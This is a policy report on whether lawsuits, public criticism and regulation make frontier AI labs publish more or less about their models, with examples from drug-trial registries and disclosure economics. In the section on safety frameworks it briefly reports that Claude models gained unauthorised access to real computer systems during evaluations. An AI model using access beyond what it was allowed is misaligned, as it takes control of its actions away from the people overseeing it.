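# How lawsuits, public criticism and regulation affect what frontier AI labs publish

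## What frontier AI developers publish, and who presses them

Frontier AI developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders can try out a model once it goes on sale, but they depend on the lab for most other facts, such as what data the model was trained on, which dangers the staff tested for and what went wrong during development. Until recently, almost no law required labs to publish any of this, and companies have made very different choices about what to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. IBM scored 95, the average was about 40, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

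People outside frontier AI labs use lawsuits, criticism and regulation to try to change what the labs publish. Observers disagree about whether this pressure gives the public more information, less, or the same as it would have had anyway.

### What a lab can publish or hold back

A research paper describes a method or finding that other scientists, including those at rival labs, can build on. When a lab releases a major new model, it usually also publishes a technical report and a system card. The technical report explains how the lab built the model and gives its scores on standard tests. The system card describes the risks the lab's staff tested for, what they found and what safeguards they added. Some labs call the system card a model card, and some combine the two documents. The practice is recent. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024) credits teams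 Brundage led at OpenAI with driving the company's first several system cards.

A safety framework is a standing policy, applied across models, that sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company updated in August 2026 and which covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of human control, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* (2026). Because a framework is a public promise, anyone can later compare the lab's conduct with it. Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, in testing or in use. Anthropic, for instance, has disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations.

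Training data is among the subjects labs disclose least about. A full account would cover where the text and images came from (the open web, licensed collections, users' conversations, people paid to write examples, other models), what the lab paid for them and how it filtered them. IBM is the only company in the 2025 index that discloses enough for an outside researcher to rebuild its training data, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by the index's researchers for Stanford's institute on human-centred AI (HAI).

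A lab also chooses whether to publish the model itself. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access over the internet, or it can release the weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that make the model work. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, and the lab cannot take it back.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 ran to about a hundred pages but left out the model's size and training data. Most companies in the 2025 index publish results from a wide range of tests, but Wan and colleagues found that they often explain too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model can score well on questions it has already seen, so readers who don't know the extent of the overlap can't tell how meaningful the score is.

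### Open weights and transparency

Releasing a model's weights does not make a lab transparent, though people often treat it as if it did. Meta released Llama 4's weights in 2025 without a technical report. Anyone who downloads the model can run, adapt and test it, but cannot learn from the weights which books or websites Meta used to train it, what its staff worried about before release, or which tests they ran and abandoned. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept the Llama models as open source, and heise's *FAIR*, an article on Meta's AI research, cites the undisclosed training data as an example of what is missing.

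Meta's score on the index fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from the index itself, because the researchers changed their criteria between the two years. Scores from the same year are easier to compare. In 2025, companies with open weights scored somewhat higher on average than companies without, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Writer, which sells a closed model to businesses, finished in the top group.

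In this report, openness means everything a lab lets outsiders see or use, including its models. Transparency is narrower and means disclosing information about a model or the company's practices. The two can change separately. For example, a lawsuit over training data might lead a lab to say less about its data while it continues to release weights, and a government might block a model whose system card is already public.

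### Courts

A court can order a lab to pay damages, and the sums at stake can be large. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright case over books. A court can also make a lab hand over documents, even if the lab goes on to win the case.

The main tool for this in the United States is discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other the documents relevant to the dispute, including emails, chat messages, drafts and test results. Lawyers can also question employees under oath. A company cannot withhold a document just because it is embarrassing, but it can ask the judge to make the other side keep trade secrets confidential. Much of what the two sides exchange never becomes public. The rest comes out when a lawyer attaches it to a public filing or reads it aloud at trial, or when a judge unseals it.

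The main exception to discovery is attorney-client privilege, which protects a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer made to get legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts. If an engineer writes to the company's lawyer that a model failed a safety test and asks what the law requires, the message is privileged, but the test result is not. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary business discussion usually doesn't make it privileged. A company can waive the privilege by sharing the advice with outsiders, and courts deny it when the client sought the advice to commit a crime or fraud.

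Anything a lab's staff write down may therefore reach an opponent years later. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that if a review shows a company knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly, the review may help to establish negligence. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to do the review. Google's parent company, Alphabet, coached employees on which words to avoid as it faced at least four major antitrust investigations. The Markup's *To Head Off Regulators, Google Makes Certain Words Taboo* (2020) described internal documents that barred employees from using words such as "market" and "network effects" in any written communication, however casual.

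Legal risk also gives labs reasons to disclose problems. A company that has warned its customers about a danger is in a better position if one of them sues. If it expects a damaging memo to surface, it may prefer to publish the finding first, in its own words and along with a remedy.

### Critics

Journalists, watchdog groups, researchers who publish ratings, employees, and legislators who write letters cannot order a lab to do anything. But they can damage its reputation and so drive away customers and staff. For a company that competes for a small pool of researchers, losing staff can hurt more than losing customers.

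Ratings lead developers to disclose more partly because raters ask them for information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) asked developers to report on 100 points of disclosure, and the 14 that took part released new information on an average of about 17 points each.

Employees put pressure on labs both while they work there and after they leave. In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's military work made public a contract clause that barred them from criticising Google for life. Dozens of British staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* (2026). Nine days after the first publicity, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has since said that it dropped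 the post-employment ban for new hires, but existing contracts are unchanged. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the protest moved Google to act.

Criticism can also lead a lab to publish less. Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said one reason for leaving was that the company had become so prominent, and so many people examined its output from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on every topic that mattered. This is one person's account, and it is fairly friendly to OpenAI; Brundage had helped write its publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable.

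### Regulators

Governments can require publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, and the EU has a voluntary code of practice for companies that want to show they comply with its AI Act. Older laws unrelated to AI can also force disclosure. Any company that sells shares to the American public must describe the risks to investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public devoted 93 of its 335 pages to them. One listed risk is that Anthropic's models could develop faster than its safety measures. Anthropic had already discussed such dangers, so the law may have added less than the page count suggests.

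Laws can also strengthen the other kinds of pressure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, recommended disclosure rules as well as protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, on the grounds that both groups can reveal information beyond what a developer chooses to release.

Governments can also block a release. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved,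 according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* (2026).

A disclosure rule may also move information out of public view. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that labs publish only a short summary of sensitive details about their internal governance and send the full account to regulators and trusted auditors through secure channels. Regulators would learn more, but the public might learn very little, and a lab that used to publish the details voluntarily would have a defensible reason to stop.

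### How a lab decides

A lab's publications usually begin with researchers who want credit for their work and want colleagues elsewhere to check it. Some also want to warn people. Others in the lab then decide whether to approve publication. Outsiders know about this approval stage mostly from reporters and former employees.

Google's procedure in 2020 is among the better documented. The company already checked papers for trade secrets, and that year it added a "sensitive topics" review, asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race or politics, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). In at least three cases, reviewers asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny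 of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a fuller version of the same story, describes one small edit, in which researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes after company reviewers asked them to. The published paper still has a sentence about fixing inaccurate translations, but a reader would hardly take it as criticism of the product.

Labs have since added further steps. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and that researchers often had to persuade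 several colleagues that a paper should be published. Meta added another review before its research lab, FAIR, could publish, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Meta denied that it had prevented anyone from publishing.

The people who approve publications worry about different things. Lawyers look for admissions and for facts that could prompt a lawsuit, such as a list of training sources, which may include copyrighted, private or even illegal material. Communications staff consider what headlines a publication will produce and how legislators will read it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of advanced AI, and of the growing influence of communications staff. A year later Tom Cunningham left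 OpenAI's economic research team and wrote in an internal message that the team was close to being the company's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* (2025), which summarises reporting by Wired. Both men had quit in disagreement, which may colour their accounts, but they describe similar pressure on research in different parts of the company.

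Security staff ask what a competitor, a foreign government or a criminal could do with the document. Their concern can conflict with safety reporting. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with outside organisations that would examine their models from within. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the labs had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that what a lab counts as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Anthropic disputed this description, saying that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and does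 not seek approval over the full text.

Companies seldom explain why they cut something from a publication, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a lawyer removed a paragraph for fear of a lawsuit or a security team removed it for fear that a rival would use it.

Some observers think pressure makes labs publish more, because they face consequences for staying silent. Others think it makes labs publish less, because any document can be used as evidence against them or attract bad press. A third group thinks competition and security determine most of these decisions and outside pressure changes little. The three groups disagree about whether copyright suits have made labs secretive about training data, whether criticism prompts labs to publish missing safety reports, whether disclosure laws have added substantive information, and whether suits over harm discourage internal research. They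 also disagree about why labs disclosed the AI agent incidents of 2026 and how much pressure affects which models labs release.

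## The case that outside pressure makes labs publish more

People who think outside pressure makes labs publish more argue that a lab normally loses little by withholding information, because most customers never ask what it has left out. Ratings, criticism, lawsuits and disclosure laws give the lab more to lose by staying silent.

The researchers who run the Foundation Model Transparency Index hold a version of this view. Wan and colleagues write that measurement "quantifies the status quo and orients progress", and they discuss the scores with the companies, giving each one a chance to improve its disclosures. For many of the most opaque subjects, they don't expect market forces alone to improve disclosure. Watchdog groups such as the Midas Project apply similar pressure by comparing labs' public safety commitments with what the labs later do.

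Bommasani and colleagues, in the report that California's governor requested, argue from the history of other industries. By the 1950s outside researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they stressed doubt in public. Litigation eventually exposed what they knew, and in 1998 the four largest American companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Oil companies modelled global warming accurately from the 1960s to the 1980s while telling the public that the science was uncertain, and later faced lawsuits too.

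Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early disclosure would have served the public and the companies. If labs' safety practices were public and independently checked, a careful lab could cite its record when sued, and labs with poor practices would be the most exposed. Labs would also compete on safety, in what the report calls a "race to the top", because "deviations would be apparent and could attract greater scrutiny". The report does not claim that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. Lawsuits did force information out of tobacco companies, but only after decades, and there is no sign that the prospect of being sued led any of them to publish sooner.

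State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presented the bill as a way of putting the report's recommendations into law.

### Why a seller might reveal bad news

Economists have a theory of when companies disclose information voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a merchant selling closed boxes that hold zero to 100 apples. The merchant knows the number and may stay silent but may not lie. If the label gives no number, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a merchant with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six. Because buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, the merchant does best by stating the true number.

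The same reasoning applies to labs. Suppose three labs have run the same safety test and scored 90, 60 and 30. Readers know the three scores but not which lab got which. If all three labs stay silent, readers can only assume the average, 60, for each. The lab that scored 90 therefore does better by publishing. Once it does, readers know the other two scored 60 and 30, so they assume 45 for each. The lab that scored 60 then publishes as well, and readers can infer that the remaining lab scored 30 even if it stays silent.

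Economists call this unravelling, because the silent sellers with the best products disclose first, then the next best, and so on. It doesn't have to happen in stages, since every lab can work out the result in advance. Grossman showed that even a monopolist whose customers will never buy again does best by disclosing everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer suspects that any omitted fact is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

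On its own, the theory is an argument against disclosure laws, because if buyers reason this way and disclosure is free, a law against lying is enough to make companies disclose. But AI companies do not disclose everything, so at least one of the theory's assumptions must be false for them. Supporters of outside pressure can accept the theory and argue that pressure makes its assumptions closer to true.

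### Why silence often pays anyway

Unravelling depends on readers noticing when a lab doesn't publish. Otherwise, they keep assuming that the lab is average. In the example, the lab with 90 still publishes, but the lab with 30 can publish nothing and readers will assume it has 60. Few people who use a chatbot have looked for its system card, let alone noticed that one was missing.

Readers must also know that the lab has something to report. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can detect withholding, and Milgrom left open the case where the buyer can't tell how much the seller knows. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release would not hurt the firm's earnings. One of his answers is that investors often can't tell whether the manager has the information.

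For example, suppose each lab has an even chance of having run the safety test, and outsiders can't tell which labs ran it. Out of every six labs, three have no result and the other three score 90, 60 and 30. The labs that scored 90 and 60 publish. The other four stay silent. Three of them have nothing to report and an average quality of 60, and the fourth is hiding its 30. Readers who reason perfectly will rate a silent lab at 52.5, the average of those four, so the lab that scored 30 gains 22.5 points by hiding its result.

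This is a serious problem in AI because a lab can run a test on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. If a lab publishes nothing about sabotage by its models, for example, it may have found something alarming or may never have looked.

Limited attention can also keep disclosure incomplete. In a variation on the sales model, Milgrom supposed that the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A lab that runs fifty tests and puts its five best results in the launch announcement is in a similar position, though its readers may be less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer.

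### How pressure can make silence costly

Ratings help readers notice missing information. Someone who never wondered where a company got its training data can see that it scored nothing on the question while a competitor scored well. New information that companies released for the 2024 index accounted for about half of the points of three developers (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer). Much of it concerned the computing power used in training, the people paid to produce training data, and the rules for users. Some of these disclosures were easy, since several companies said only that they used no paid data workers. Companies also set up internal procedures for preparing their reports, according to Wan and colleagues, which suggests that the ratings reached the people who decide what to publish.

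Some of the gain probably came from the researchers asking for reports, which they first did in 2024, rather than from fear of a low score. The gain did not last, as average scores fell in 2025.

Critics, employees and outside testers can reduce the problem Dye described by telling the public that the information exists. Once a former employee says that a lab ran a test, people can no longer take the lab's silence to mean that it never ran it. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* analyzes a related case, where some investors may know whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to know, the worse a firm's news has to be before the firm will withhold it.

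Outside testers can produce results themselves, but they often need the lab's cooperation. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who publishes a flaw risks losing access to the model or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent testing. Without that protection, labs can weaken the pressure that outside testing puts on them.

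A law can make labs more likely to produce the information. Suppose a legal duty in the earlier example raises the share of labs that run the test from 50% to 90%. Readers then rate a silent lab at 37.5 instead of 52.5, so the lab that scored 30 gains only 7.5 points by hiding its result. A law can also specify the questions labs must answer, which makes it harder for them to report only their best results. It can punish false answers too, which matters because Grossman's merchant could write any number on the box if there were no penalty for lying.

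The case for outside pressure is much weaker if disclosure is a heavy burden on labs. Bommasani and colleagues answer that labs already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, can publish what competitors already know with little commercial harm, and can give sensitive details to the government instead. They believe labs could disclose considerably more before compromising security or trade secrets. That is a judgement about a young industry, and it is more persuasive for safety tests than for training methods.

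Some scholars also worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing else changes. In response, the California report says that public disclosure gives journalists, academics and governments something to act on, particularly if they have planned in advance how to use it. It acknowledges that transparency alone will not remedy a harm.

### Drug trials

The best precedent comes from medicine, where companies were once largely free to publish only the trials that went well. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over the antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil. Dyer (2004), in *GlaxoSmithKline faces US lawsuit over concealment of trial results*, reported that the suit accused the company of "repeated and persistent fraud" for concealing studies suggesting the drug did not work for depressed adolescents.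 The evidence included a leaked company memo.

Within weeks of being sued, GlaxoSmithKline posted the full results of its paediatric Paxil trials and announced that it would release trial data on all its medicines. It settled in August for $2.5 million, calling the accusations unfounded. The settlement required it to keep an online registry for ten years, with summaries of every trial it had sponsored since late December 2000. The summaries had to cover side effects, changes of method partway through and trials that ended early, among other things (Kondro 2004, *New standard of disclosure set for clinical trials*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*, no other major drug maker had yet agreed to disclose all its studies.

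The settlement bound one company, but in September 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its member journals would refuse to publish any sponsor's trial unless the sponsor had entered it in a public registry. Trials already under way had until September 13, 2005 to register. Drug companies and researchers at first objected that registration would be burdensome and stifle competition, according to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008).

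Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the main American registry before and after the deadline.

| | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Treatment trials registered by industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Treatment trials registered by universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
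| Companies registering trials | 328 | 575 |

Most of the increase came in the weeks around September 13. This suggests that the journals' rule was the immediate cause, since the GlaxoSmithKline settlement had no deadline on that date. The lawsuit may have influenced the editors' decision to act, but we can't tell from the counts.

Many of the new entries contained little information. The field for a trial's main outcome, the result by which it would succeed or fail, was optional, and companies left it blank for almost a quarter of the trials they registered in those months. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of its 224 trials, and Novartis for 8 of 239.

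Later audits found that the problem persisted. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* examined trials in the journals that had made the rule. Even at the last update before publication, more than a third of the entries lacked information on outcomes in the proper field, and researchers had substantively changed the main outcome in 17% of trials. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* looked at a later sample of 389 trials with a clearly registered main outcome and found that a third had changed at least one main outcome by publication. A researcher who can switch outcomes after seeing the data can still hide a failure. Many trials were also never registered. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015.

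A 2007 American law that required sponsors to register trials and post their results seems to have increased disclosure for the trials it covered. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the law applied. Registration rose from 64% to 100%, and the share with results in the registry rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, 17 of the 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of six afterwards. Six is a small sample, but this is evidence that the law did more than add paperwork and that the public learned about failures.

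The comparison with drug trials is weakened by two differences. A trial needs patients, doctors and approval from an ethics board, so people outside the company usually know about it, but they have no similar way to learn of an internal model test. The journals also controlled publication, which researchers badly wanted, whereas no one outside a lab decides whether it publishes a system card.

### Does the legal minimum become the maximum?

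Critics of disclosure laws object that companies that used to disclose more than the law requires will cut back to the minimum. Suppose three labs disclose 70, 40 and 10 items of information. A legal minimum of 30 raises the total from 120 to 140 if the first two labs carry on as before. If all three settle at 30, the total falls to 90, and the public is less informed than it was before the law.

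The drug registries offer some support for the objection. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials with no summary results in the American registry as of October 2020. The study counted only four of them as covered by the American law, which is probably far too few, because the tracking data did not yet reflect a February 2020 court ruling that extended the law to trials from 2007 to 2017. But the study also points to a large gap between what laws required and what the World Health Organization recommends, since only 1.6% of the trials met the recommendations. An older American law required companies to name the treatment under test but did not say how informative the entry had to be, so some wrote phrases such as "investigational drug". In May 2005, 91% of Merck's records had entries that vague.

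But by October of the same year Merck had cut the figure to under 1% by adding drug names or serial numbers to its old records. The law had not changed, but the journals had started asking for the same information and could refuse to publish a company's trial without it. Companies also registered many trials that the law did not cover. These made up 45% of the industry trials added between May and October, compared with 4% of those on the registry in May. The registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, most of them outside the current law's requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

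So companies can go well beyond a legal minimum, but in this case they did so because someone else asked for more. AI companies are rated on transparency, but the ratings have so far worked less well than the journals' rule. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies "aim to avoid particularly low rankings but also lack incentives to be highly transparent". If that is right, a rating can lead companies to disclose just enough to avoid a low ranking, and a law that requires no more than the big labs already disclose would change little.

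## The case that outside pressure makes labs publish less

People who think outside pressure makes labs publish less argue that a lab that looks for problems gives opposing lawyers evidence and reporters headlines, while a lab that never looked has nothing to hand over. Managers who notice this will publish less. They may also cancel some studies before anyone starts them and tell staff to put less in writing. Cancelling studies would do the most damage, because leaks, court orders and disclosure laws can't reveal findings that nobody made.

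### How a safety study becomes evidence

In the United States, someone harmed by a product can sue the maker for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, or for failing to warn customers of a danger. The plaintiff usually has to show that the maker knew or reasonably should have known about the risk, as Dana (2010) explains in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, an article on nanotechnology safety.

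Suppose a lab's researchers find that its chatbot sometimes encourages users to stop taking their medication. A lawyer for a harmed user can then demand the study in discovery and use it to argue that the lab knew about the problem. Without the study, the lawyer would have to argue that the lab should have foreseen it. Courts have long accepted companies' safety reports and risk analyses as proof of what the companies knew or could have foreseen, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on legal responsibility for AI systems.

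Labs' public promises can also become evidence against them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when labs acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that those standards amount to reasonable care. For example, labs have committed to following a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that calls for a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, but many seem to have no such plan. A published list of training data could similarly be used against a lab in a copyright suit.

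A lab's lawyers therefore have reasons to review research before it circulates, soften its wording or stop it. Lawyers have behaved this way in cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers now often coordinate a company's whole response to a hack, including the technical investigation, partly because companies expect legal privilege to keep the findings confidential. Some lawyers told the researchers that they had tried to keep risk assessments from highlighting glaring weaknesses, for instance with red labels, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*.

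After the 2019 theft of 100 million Capital One customers' personal data, a federal court ordered the company to give its investigators' report to the people suing it. The ruling led lawyers to push harder to limit written reports and recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). This made it harder for companies to learn from attacks, and for insurers to tell which defences worked.

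*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, says there is no reason to think AI will be immune. But a hacked company must find out what happened to repair its systems, whatever its lawyers would prefer, while a lab can often skip a study altogether.

### Why a lab might choose not to know

Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) explains why a company would avoid researching the dangers of its products. Someone who blames a chemical for their cancer must produce research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research. If it does none, probably nobody else will, and the lawsuit fails. If it does the research and finds a danger, it has supplied the evidence the plaintiff needed.

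Careful testing does not reliably protect a manufacturer from liability. Some courts excuse a company that met the scientific standards of its time, but others do not, and plaintiffs can usually choose where to sue. A jury may also decide that the testing fell slightly short, and then the company's own results count against it. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market, and partly blamed the liability rules. The figure can't show how much the rules contributed, because testing also costs money and regulators did not insist on it for most chemicals.

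A lab can face the same choice. This example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, for a lab deciding whether to study a possible harm from its model.

| Choice | Benefit to the lab | Chance of having to pay | Amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the study and publish it | 10 | 3% | 1,000 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Do the study and withhold it | 5 | 2% | 2,000 | 5 − 40 = −35 |
| Never do the study | 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

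Publishing a study improves the lab's reputation and its product, but it also helps people who were harmed prove their case. Withholding the study makes a lawsuit less likely to succeed, but if the study becomes public anyway, the lab pays twice as much because the court punishes concealment. A lab that never does the study gets no benefit from it but has the smallest losses.

If a law requires the study, the lab can't skip it, and publishing the results (−20) is better for the lab than withholding them (−35). A law that only requires labs to publish the studies they do doesn't have this effect, because the lab can still choose not to do one.

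That weaker law can even leave everyone knowing less. Suppose a withheld study would never come out, so a lab that withheld one would face the same 1% chance of paying 1,000 as a lab that had done no study. Withholding would then leave the lab with −5 (5 − 10), compared with −10 for not doing the study, so it would do the study, keep it private and perhaps fix the problem. If a law then forced it to publish, doing the study would leave it with −20, so it would stop doing the study.

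Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found the same trade-off in a formal model. Consumers are better off if companies must reveal what they know, but companies learn more about their products' risks when they may keep bad results quiet. In a 2006 version of the paper, they showed that the trade-off also holds when companies are liable for negligence, but not under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. A company under strict liability has no reason to care whether the information comes out, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

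Not studying a risk protects a lab less in court than the example may suggest. Courts can treat a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, and *Operational Agency* argues that AI developers are in an especially weak position because they often already have warning signs. In the example, publishing becomes the better choice if a lab that skipped the study would have more than a 2% chance of having to pay.

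Dana argues that makers have more reason to avoid research because victims are unlikely to trace the harm without the maker's help, and because the law leans towards requiring proof that the maker actually knew of it. If particles in a wrinkle cream damage users' organs decades later, few victims will suspect the cream. Wagner likewise limits the argument to delayed harms that have many possible causes. A user who follows dangerous advice from a chatbot may have a transcript of it, but a slow effect on the mood or beliefs of millions of users would be hard to prove without the lab's own data. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to discourage research on gradual effects than on harms that are easy to trace.

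*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) points out that if a legal claim requires proof of recklessness or worse, developers might avoid liability by not investigating what their model says or why. Even under a negligence rule, they might spend money on boilerplate warnings and neglect accuracy.

The example also leaves out what the lab does with the results. If it fixes the problem, fewer people get hurt and fewer can sue, so the 3% chance may fall. *Catastrophic Liability* concludes from its case studies that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. Labs also have to test their models to sell them. Legal risk is therefore unlikely to stop all safety research, but it could lead a lab to drop a study that no customer has asked for and whose results it doesn't know how to act on.

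Several proposals try to reduce the risk a company takes on when it studies the harms its products might cause. Dana would give limited protection from lawsuits to nanotechnology companies that test their products before and after they go on sale, as long as the government oversees the testing and the public can see the main results. A company that knew of a harm and ignored it would get no protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests letting companies report AI incidents anonymously to a government database, which could publish general trends. These reports would help the industry learn, but readers couldn't use them to judge any one lab.

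### What companies do when shareholders sue

Accounting researchers have studied how lawsuits affect disclosure at large numbers of public companies. Managers can choose whether to forecast their company's earnings, and shareholders may sue them for misleading investors or withholding bad news. Researchers can compare the number of forecasts before and after the legal risk changes.

Skinner (1994) studied 93 NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. On average, they volunteered information about earnings only once for every ten quarterly announcements. But according to Billings and Cedergren (2015), in *Strategic Silence, Insider Selling and Litigation Risk*, 25% of companies facing very bad news warned investors in advance, while only 6% of those facing very good news announced it early. Skinner attributed the difference to fear of lawsuits, since a manager who has warned shareholders is harder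 to accuse of hiding the truth.

This suggests that legal pressure can lead companies to disclose bad news, though three in four companies in Skinner's sample still said nothing. Billings and Cedergren found that a similar share stayed silent after 2000, that managers who sold more of their own shares were less likely to warn, and that warning lowered the risk of a lawsuit. Researchers disagree about how well disclosure protects a company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) describes a study of court cases after a 1995 law restricting shareholder suits. The study found higher litigation costs after disclosure.

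Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, compared companies' disclosures before and after 827 class actions filed against them between 1996 and 2005. Afterwards the companies were less likely to hold a conference call about earnings or to issue a forecast. The forecasts they did issue covered shorter periods, gave numbers less often and used wider ranges. Managers' forecasts remained as accurate as before, so a decline in forecasting ability does not explain the change. Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that litigation leads companies to cut disclosures that someone might later hold against them.

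Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, suggested that a lawsuit might lead managers to disclose less because they see first-hand how the other side uses their earlier disclosures to try to prove wrongdoing. But Lowry also noted that managers treat good and bad news differently when they are trying to avoid lawsuits.

Billings and colleagues (2021), in *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?*, compared companies sued by shareholders in 654 suits from 2001 to 2015 with similar companies that had not been sued. The sued companies issued fewer forecasts overall, as Rogers and Van Buskirk had found, but they cut back on good news and warned of bad news more often and earlier. The complaints help to explain the added warnings, since 43% alleged that the company had given no warning and the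 other 57% that its warnings were insufficient.

Comparing companies before and after a lawsuit gives weak evidence of the lawsuit's effect, because the way a company discloses can provoke the suit. Two groups of researchers avoided this problem by studying legal changes that no single company controlled, and they got opposite results.

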